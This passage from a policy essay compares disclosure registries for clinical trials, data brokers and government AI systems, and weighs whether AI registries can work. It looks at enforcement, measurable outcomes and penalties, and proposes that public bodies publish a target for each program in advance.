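A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and devices and required summary results within a year of completion. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias…* compared trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law applied. The registry had results for 10% of the earlier trials and all 41 of the later ones. Among trials without a positive result, 17 of 29 were unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation before the law applied, compared with one of six afterwards. The companies behind these drugs were asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval, so they had a strong reason to keep it satisfied.

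The record across all trials is much worse. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be required to report results had none on the registry. The other 70.4% may include trials that reported late, so the share that met the one-year deadline is presumably below 70%.

The FDA can fine sponsors who ignore a formal notice. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The table of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists no fine for any of the eight. Campaigners had petitioned the agency to send at least 250 warnings a year and fine those who still refused. It agreed to publish its warnings in a dashboard but declined to impose fines, citing its discretion, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

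The FDA sent 232 warnings in about 13 years, which is very few given that on 30 March 2026 it had to send reminders about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. It has since sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, in Fierce Biotech). The number of formal notices may be small partly because the warnings work. The Bennett Institute at Oxford has done some of the monitoring itself because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. Its *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue trials and adds up the fines the government could have imposed.

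A duty without fines still seems better than no duty. When researchers tested a new tracking tool on thirty British universities in October 2020, 89.6% of the universities' overdue trials on the American registry had no results there, and only four of those trials were legally required to report. This figure exaggerates the effect of the law, since a British university has less reason to update an American website. EU law requires results within a year and allows fines, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France only 21% of public-sector trials completed in 2021 had results in a registry within three years, compared with 69% of private-sector ones. This is discouraging for AI registries, because public bodies are the main registrants in most countries.

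### Data brokers that appear on one list and not another

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who are mostly not their customers. California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont require them to register, and the lists overlap enough that comparing them shows which brokers might be missing from each. *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, from the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, describes a comparison made with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation. The two groups merged the states' lists as they stood in April 2025 and found 750 brokers on at least one. The table gives EFF's figures for how many were missing from each state's list.

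| State | Brokers registered elsewhere but not there | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 524 | 70% |

Some of these brokers did not break the law. A company that sells only Texans' data does not have to register in California, and one that has left the business does not have to renew. At least one company on the Vermont list had in fact registered. The comparison also misses brokers that have registered nowhere, so it cannot give the total number of offenders.

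California was slow to enforce its registration requirement. Some years earlier, The Record had asked the state about its low total. The state replied that its target of 1,000 registrations was only a rough estimate and that it had contacted companies that failed to complete the form or pay the $400 fee. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse knew of no action for failing to register at the time. Its *Registered Data Brokers in the United States* (2021) lists the penalty as $100 a day. That amounts to $36,500 for a full year, which a large broker could treat as a running cost. By 2025 California had brought what EFF called a handful of cases. EFF and the Clearinghouse sent their findings to all four states and asked them to investigate.

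California now has a better reason to pursue data brokers that fail to register. Its Delete Act provides for a tool through which residents can ask brokers to erase their data, but it works only for registered brokers. Residents therefore cannot use it to ask an unregistered broker to erase their data, whereas omissions from most AI registries only leave readers less informed.

The same comparison would work for AI, because suppliers sell one product to many public bodies. If ten Dutch municipalities have registered a supplier's program, an auditor could ask the supplier which other municipalities have bought it and check whether they have registered it too. The comparison would work less well for software that agencies build themselves, and agencies could still disagree about whether the rules cover their use of a product.

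### Which conditions AI registries meet

The older registries differ in five conditions that affect whether disclosure can change anything. AI registries also vary, so the last column describes what is typical of them.

| Condition | Water reports | Toxics Release Inventory | US trial registry | Data broker lists | AI registries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Violations of legal limits | Amounts released | Outcome named in advance | None | Rare |
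| Reader able to act | Barely, since utilities are monopolies | Investors and neighbours | Doctors, researchers, journal editors | Consumers, with a deletion tool | Journalists and regulators more than people affected |
| Standard units | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Checks on accuracy | Compulsory tests, with gaps in reporting | Calls to facilities, air monitors | Staff review, comparison with articles | Comparison of state lists | Few |
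| Penalty | Failing to report is a violation | Fines | Fines allowed but not imposed | Daily fines, few cases | None in many countries |

Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for a tool other than disclosure when there is no agreed measure, when officials cannot explain the risk clearly or when the agency lacks the capacity to run the scheme. AI registries often lack an agreed measure. Britain's template lets each department choose its own performance measure, and the Dutch form does not ask for one. New York's impact ratios for hiring tools are an exception, but missing data about applicants makes them unreliable. A single measure for all AI would make little sense, because a translation tool and a fraud score go wrong in different ways. Measures for one type of system, such as the share of fraud checks that find nothing, are more realistic.

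Organisations can also manipulate a standard measure. Weil and colleagues cite research in which hospitals that had to publish some results became less willing to admit high-risk patients. If the city that uses ClaimRank had to publish how many of its checks find nothing, it could improve the figure by selecting claims more carefully, or by counting trivial errors as problems. To prevent such miscounting, the form would have to define a problem, and someone would have to reopen a sample of claims.

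The condition about readers matters less than the theory implies, at least for organisations that can fix their own faults. Water utilities improved even though their customers could not switch suppliers. However, the utilities were comparing their results with fixed legal limits. An official who writes a paragraph for an AI registry about a program's purpose may learn nothing about how often the program is wrong.

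AI rules vary most in their penalties. China can keep a chatbot offline, the EU's largest fines for failing to register should apply from December 2027, and the Dutch registry remains voluntary. The FDA's record suggests that the maximum fine matters less than whether anyone expects to be fined.

AI registries could require a primary outcome without waiting for an agreed measure. Before switching ClaimRank on, the city would publish the target it will use to judge the program, for example that at least 40% of checks should find a problem. A year later it would have to add the actual figure, which in this case is 22%. The city could still set an easy target, but it could no longer switch to "95.2% accurate" after seeing the results. The registry would also need staff to pursue cities that never report the actual figure.
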